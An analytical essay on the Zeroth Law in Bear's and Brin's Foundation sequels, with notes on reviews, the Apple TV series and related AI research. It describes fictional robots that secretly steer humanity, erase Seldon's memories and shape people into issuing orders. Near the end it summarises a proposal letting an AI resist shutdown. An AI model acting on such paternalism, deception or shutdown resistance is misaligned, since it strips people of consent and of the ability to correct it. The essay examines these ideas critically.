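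If Daneel is right, though, his guidance has helped to create the kind of person most likely to wreck it. Seldon also sees that a mutant stronger than Vara Liso could concentrate all control in one person, whom his equations cannot include. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* points out that this foreshadows the Mule, the mutant conqueror who upsets the Plan in Asimov's original stories. Under the Zeroth Law, Daneel ought to count the risk of such a mutant among the harms he has caused.

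Daneel changes his mind to some extent. He accepts that the robots' role is nearly over, and cites the rise of the mentalics, a genetic change in humans, as one reason. But he reaches this view without asking people whether they want his guidance, though he had 20,000 years in which to do so.

### Can anyone consent to Daneel?

Brin's main objection would hold even if every forecast came true. He told the panel that the Three Laws cannot control robots once they become "smart enough to be lawyers", because such robots will interpret the laws however they like. The Zeroth Law makes it even easier for them to do so.

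The older laws still bother these robots, however, and it helps if a human orders them to do what they already intend. In Brin's account, they raise humans to give those orders. They mould Seldon to be obsessed with predictability, then ask him to design a society that equations can describe. They do the same with Golan Trevize, who chooses the Galaxy's future in Asimov's last sequels and is supposed to have a gift for being right. Brin thinks Trevize has no such gift, and that the robots raised him to believe in it so that he would order what they had already decided.

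Consent obtained like this is worth very little. Nobody chooses their own upbringing, and we usually still think adults can consent to things, but parents don't normally design a child's character to receive a particular instruction forty years later. A grown child can also look back, find out how its parents raised it, and rebel. Daneel prevents this by taking away the memories.

In Bear's novel, Daneel rejects part of this charge. He tells Lodovik that humans invented psychohistory tens of thousands of years ago without help from robots, and that Seldon is its most brilliant exponent. Daneel directed the work but did not create it. He then goes to see Seldon, who has given up on the Plan. Chapter 88 describes what Daneel means to offer as at most a partial truth, which will adjust the course of Seldon's life, and he intends to erase the memory of the meeting afterwards. He brings Dors,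 and also Klia, whose kind had shaken Seldon's faith in his equations. Daneel asks Seldon to show him what must be done and says he expects an answer within minutes.

Seldon asks Klia to give his mind a small push. His gloom clears, and he sees that her descendants and those of her companion Brann could balance any future tyrant, so the Plan can go on. Daneel came to hear this conclusion. Seldon asked for the push, and the reasoning may well be his own, but Daneel had picked the visitors and the question.

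Klia secretly blocks Daneel's attempt to erase Seldon's memory of the meeting. Seldon then arranges to hide her and Brann from Daneel, so that mentalics will be able to oppose the Giskardians if they ever try to take control again. Planch, who helps to lay the false trail, asks how anyone can know that Daneel didn't plan this apparently free decision, and Lodovik replies that it isn't his problem. Seldon's solution is also not much more open than Daneel's. He keeps it from his own granddaughter until late, and the descendants of these mentalics are to hide for centuries and then conquer in secret.

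### A robot with a conscience

In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Bear agrees with Brin that the Zeroth Law leaves robots to interpret their circumstances, and concludes that they must have "the equivalent of a conscience". The two views are compatible, since Brin describes what a robot could get away with under the law and Bear describes what it would need to follow the law well. Bear doesn't excuse Daneel, whom he calls "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", and he says that Asimov was well aware of the law's dire implications. But he also sees Daneel as a tragic figure, neither human nor entirely robot. He doubts that Daneel would welcome the burden, which a robot cannot put down because it must serve forever.

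The novel partly supports this by showing that Daneel can feel regret and learn from a critic. Before the visit to Seldon, he notices a disturbance in himself that he refuses to name, but the word "sorrow" comes up anyway. He promises that Dors will be with Seldon at the end of Seldon's life, when Seldon will be allowed to remember. He also listens to Lodovik and says that Lodovik's arguments have made him think.

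Daneel still goes to Seldon's apartment intending to erase the visit from Seldon's memory. A conscience may make him sorry about that, but he can't use it to check whether his forecast is right. People with consciences make terrible mistakes, and they often find out because someone they have hurt complains. Daneel has arranged his work so that hardly anybody knows enough to complain. Lodovik could argue with him only because Lodovik was a robot and already knew what Daneel was doing.

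Daneel can probably never retire, either. Lodovik asks whether he foresees no more disasters and feels no need to prevent them. Daneel answers that there will be disasters and that the robots will probably have to balance them, but only indirectly. He can hardly say anything else under a law that forbids him to let humanity come to harm through inaction. In the last lines of the novel, he watches Planch's ship leave Trantor and tells himself that he must resist the urge to help, at least for now. Then he thinks that humanity may be about to undergo a kind of birth, and that perhaps he could contribute to it.

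## How was the novel received, and what became of its robot schism?

Reviewers disagreed about what sort of book Bear had written. Gary K. Wolfe, reviewing it in the science fiction magazine *Locus* in March 1998, read it as a book about free will and determinism, a problem he found even in the title. Locus Online's *Recent New and Notable* (1998) quotes from his review. Wolfe thought the *Foundation* series had stayed popular because science fiction is so close to history, and especially because the idea of manipulating history is so seductive. In his view, Bear's book, like the rest of the series, succeeds or fails on its ideas.

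Other readers noticed the robots first. Silver wanted the word "robot" in the title, and liked the account of Seldon's trial best, where one chapter quotes Asimov's version verbatim. The online review *Foundation and Chaos by Greg Bear* says many readers consider it a flaw that the book is more a robot novel than a *Foundation* novel. The reviewer thinks robots talk to each other more here than in possibly all the other *Foundation* novels combined. But the reviewer had loved Asimov's robot books, and much preferred Bear's volume to Benford's, which had been putting the reviewer to sleep.

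Wolfe's reading is compatible with theirs, because the character who most clearly gains free will is a robot, Lodovik. Bear had also wanted to write about predestination and freedom from the start. Still, a reader who came for Seldon and his equations could fairly complain about how often the robot plot interrupts Seldon's story.

### Brin's sequel

Bear's novel ends with Seldon hiding the mentalics Klia and Brann so that their descendants can resist Daneel's robots. In the opening chapters of Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), set about a year later, Daneel knows where the couple is. He has ordered Seldon's robot wife, Dors, to look after them and encourage them to have as many babies as possible. This makes the pilot Mors Planch's earlier suspicion that Daneel had planned Seldon's act of independence look reasonable, though Brin may simply have needed the characters.

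Daneel has also captured thirty Calvinians and sent them to a secret repair world to be converted to the Zeroth Law. He evidently planned to do this without the kind of argument he had with Lodovik in the prison cell. Lodovik (spelled "Lodovic" by Brin) hijacked the shipment, and the Calvinians now seem to work for him.

Lodovik then offers Dors a truce and a gift. She distrusts him because he chooses to behave ethically and might one day choose differently. She reasons that the First and Zeroth Laws both oblige her to act against him, but she goes to the meeting anyway. On the way, she remembers that during her marriage she got used to consulting a human, and that it felt right.

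The gift is Giskard's head, and Dors then learns how the Zeroth Law began. Switzer (2018) quotes the key passage in a review of *Foundation's Triumph*. Dors still thinks Daneel was right about the law and the early Calvinians were wrong, but she is upset that he and Giskard went ahead "without consulting any humans at all". Lodovik made the same accusation in Bear's novel, but Daneel could blame an accident for Lodovik's doubts. He can't dismiss Dors that way, because her laws are undamaged and she believes in the Zeroth Law. She disobeys him and sets off to find Seldon.

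### Seldon as judge

She is competing for Seldon with several groups of robots, which, according to Asimov Reviews' *Foundation's Triumph*, want him because he has enough prestige to settle their differences or bring down their enemies. There are many more groups by now. Olson, in a review of *Foundation's Triumph*, explains that both the Giskardians and the Calvinians have splintered, and that robots have fought wars against each other in secret. Olson calls these schisms brilliant and thinks they would have happened that way. Asimov Reviews had trouble keeping the factions straight, and compares them to the near-identical Judean rebel groups in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*.

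Olson adds that the robots kept their wars secret because they all agreed that people would be harmed by learning that robots lived among them. This differs sharply from Brin's 1996 plan, in which his Calvinians would believe that humans should know the truth about their past. If every faction hides for people's own good, then all of them are paternalistic and disagree only about how far to go.

Seldon is eighty, in a wheelchair and bored when a soil inspector named Horis Antic brings him a puzzle. Antic's soil data seem to match the locations of "chaos worlds", planets that become brilliantly creative and then collapse into violence. When the two investigate, rebels from one of these worlds take over their yacht and show Seldon ancient ships full of records of the human past. Robots then seize the yacht and, with Seldon's permission, destroy the ships and records. Brin had complained in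 1996 that robots like to have a human order them to do what they already intend, and Seldon fills that role here.

One of the rebels turns out to be a Calvinian robot in disguise. His faction kidnaps Seldon, takes him to Earth, and offers to send him five hundred years into the future to judge Daneel's real plan for humanity when it is revealed. In Bear's novel, the Calvinians wanted to remove psychohistory from Seldon's mind. Asking for his verdict, even by force, suits their beliefs much better. But one man would still be deciding for a quadrillion people, and Daneel has shaped his life and edited his memory. Daneel and Seldon's granddaughter Wanda stop the Calvinians before the trial can take place.

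### Reopening Asimov's future

The plan that Seldon would have judged comes from Asimov's late novels. *Foundation's Edge* (1982) introduced Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind, and its hero chose to let that mind spread across the Galaxy as "Galaxia". *Foundation and Earth* (1986) revealed that Daneel was behind it. Seldon's thousand-year Plan, only half finished, now looked like a temporary measure.

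Brin's Seldon doesn't try to prevent Galaxia. In his last conversation with Daneel, he predicts that the second Empire will include it alongside both Foundations. He bets that people will still be publishing new editions of the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years, which a single galactic mind would hardly need to do. Brin's first page quotes the 117th edition, published in year 1054 of the Foundation's calendar, so Seldon seems to win the bet. People apparently still have their own future. But the entry also says that Seldon spent his last months "uneventfully", so people apparently still don't know what the robots did.

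Asimov's last novels end about halfway through the thousand years, so Brin could do this without contradicting their events. Asimov Reviews is grateful to be rid of Gaia and says that Brin in essence undoes much of the two books. Carey's review, another of *Foundation's Triumph*, is more cautious and stays closer to the plot. Carey thinks Daneel appears to have won, but sees hope that the Foundation will prove tougher than either he or Seldon believed.

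Carey also makes the good criticism that Daneel looks for the safest path for humanity and that his laws leave him unable to distinguish it from the best one. The Zeroth Law forbids harm but doesn't require a robot to do humanity any good. A robot that follows it has no reason to accept a risk for something better, so a species merged into one peaceful mind looks ideal to it.

In other ways Brin is kinder to Daneel than Bear was. In Bear's novel, Lodovik cites the ruined planet Madder Loss as proof that Daneel's policy is wrong. Brin's Seldon lists Madder Loss among the chaos worlds and thinks it nearly set off chaos across the Galaxy. If he is right, Daneel was containing something like an epidemic. The trilogy blames the outbreaks partly on disease, an explanation that Olson found labored and couldn't quite follow. Seldon is not impartial, however, since he spent years as First Minister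 suppressing such worlds.

Reviews of the sequel were mixed. Olson thought it easily the best of the three books, while Publishers Weekly's review, *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), called it preachy and complained of a universe in which humans are "impotent, amnesiac creator-gods". Brin describes Asimov's universe similarly in his blog essay *The Robots and Foundation Universe* (2015), writing that the robots had ended up with all the memory and volition, while their supposed masters had amnesia and no control over their future. He believes Asimov saw this problem and invented Gaia to solve it. Kirkus Reviews, which had not seen Bear's volume, couldn't decide whether the whole project was a wonderful idea or a "sterile retrospective rewrite".

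### The Robot Wars on television

The third season of Apple TV's *Foundation* (2025) also describes a past war between robots over the Zeroth Law. The show's version of Daneel is called Demerzel, a name Asimov's Daneel used at the imperial court. In the season premiere, she tells a nun how the other robots died, and /Film's *Foundation Season 3 Finally Explains How The Robot Wars Started* summarises her account. Thousands of years ago, robots began to argue about what counted as harming humans, and one proposed the Zeroth Law. Humans were heading for extinction through their own actions, and the robots went to war with each other because they could not agree on whether to harm some people to save the rest.

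| | Bear's novel | The television series |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute | Whether robots have any duty to humanity as a whole | What counts as harm, and whether to hurt some humans to save the species |
| When they fight | During Seldon's lifetime | Thousands of years before Seldon |
| How they fight | In secret, through spies and mentalics | In a war, with Demerzel as a general |
| What humans do | Most never find out, and Linge Chen lets the captured robots go | They destroy every robot except Demerzel |
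| Daneel or Demerzel afterwards | Free, and still guiding the Galaxy in secret | A captive whom Emperor Cleon I forced to serve his dynasty |

The sides differ too. According to /Film, some of the robots in the series were tempted to let humanity die so that they would be free of its laws. Bear's Calvinians don't want this, because their creed is centered on serving individual people. Demerzel also faces a conflict that Bear's Daneel doesn't, because she is bound to serve the Empire while Seldon's predictions imply that humanity needs it to fall.

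/Film doesn't mention Bear, and neither does Looper's *Foundation Season 3*, which traces Demerzel's law to *Robots and Empire*. There is no evidence that the show's writers borrowed from him. They could easily have developed the idea from Asimov's work, because once two robots have adopted a law that overrides the First, it is natural to ask what other robots would think of it. A robot war is also closer to Brin's sequel than to Bear's novel.

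The schism goes back to Brin's plans at the 1996 panel with Bear and colleagues, four years after Asimov's death, but Asimov now sometimes gets the credit for it. For example, an article in the online magazine Meer describes "Giscardians", their opponents and a "Robot Civil War" as parts of Asimov's future history.

### The novel and real AI

Bear's novel has had no visible influence on AI research, and researchers who write about robot laws generally cite only Asimov. Meer's article discusses real robots too, but uses the name "Giskardian" only when retelling the story. Meer warns that a Nazi-like regime could build real robots that regarded a minority as a threat to humanity, and that the Zeroth Law would then require them to wipe that minority out.

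The trilogy's most direct link to the subject is Brin, who discussed in a 2018 blog post a proposal by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin for rules to govern algorithms and the companies that use them. Brin suggested that he might be the world's expert on the Three Laws after writing *Foundation's Triumph*. He objected that Balkin's rules lack the strict ranking of Asimov's, but he didn't mention the schism.

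Some researchers have tried Asimov's laws with and without the Zeroth. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes both versions among its hand-written rule sets for robots. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained a small language model on a code-hacking task, which can make a model behave unethically in general. During training, the model reviewed its own answers against a version of the Three Laws, and the answers it judged unethical became examples of what to avoid. This prevented the bad behaviour. Adding the Zeroth Law made a negligible difference, but so did replacing the laws with the question "what would Jesus do?"

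That result gives the Calvinian position little support. Kolář measured the model's behaviour with 24 benign questions, which are unlikely to force a choice between one person and humanity, the only case in which the two sets of laws lead to different answers.

*Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (Tait 2025) is closer to the Calvinian position, though it too cites only Asimov. Tait's revised First Law requires an AI to keep the expected damage to each identifiable human below a legal threshold, unless that person has consented to more. The AI may not add up harms across people, so a medical robot could not kill one patient to give organs to several others. The AI also looks only a limited time ahead, which would rule out planning on Daneel's scale.

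But Tait allows an AI to compare totals when every available option would push someone over the threshold. Daneel could say that a collapsing Empire is that sort of emergency. Tait would also let an AI resist being shut down if the shutdown would predictably increase harm, and Daneel could use that to justify staying in charge for another 20,000 years.

In *Opaque Benevolence*, Dongre (2025) makes a complaint much like Dors's in Brin's sequel. He thinks AI assistants protect the individual user too much and the wider public too little, which he calls a violation of the spirit of the Zeroth Law. He objects just as strongly to the hidden instructions that govern the assistants, because users can neither inspect nor contest the moral judgements behind them. He wants assistants to explain such trade-offs and to defer to people on genuinely contested questions.
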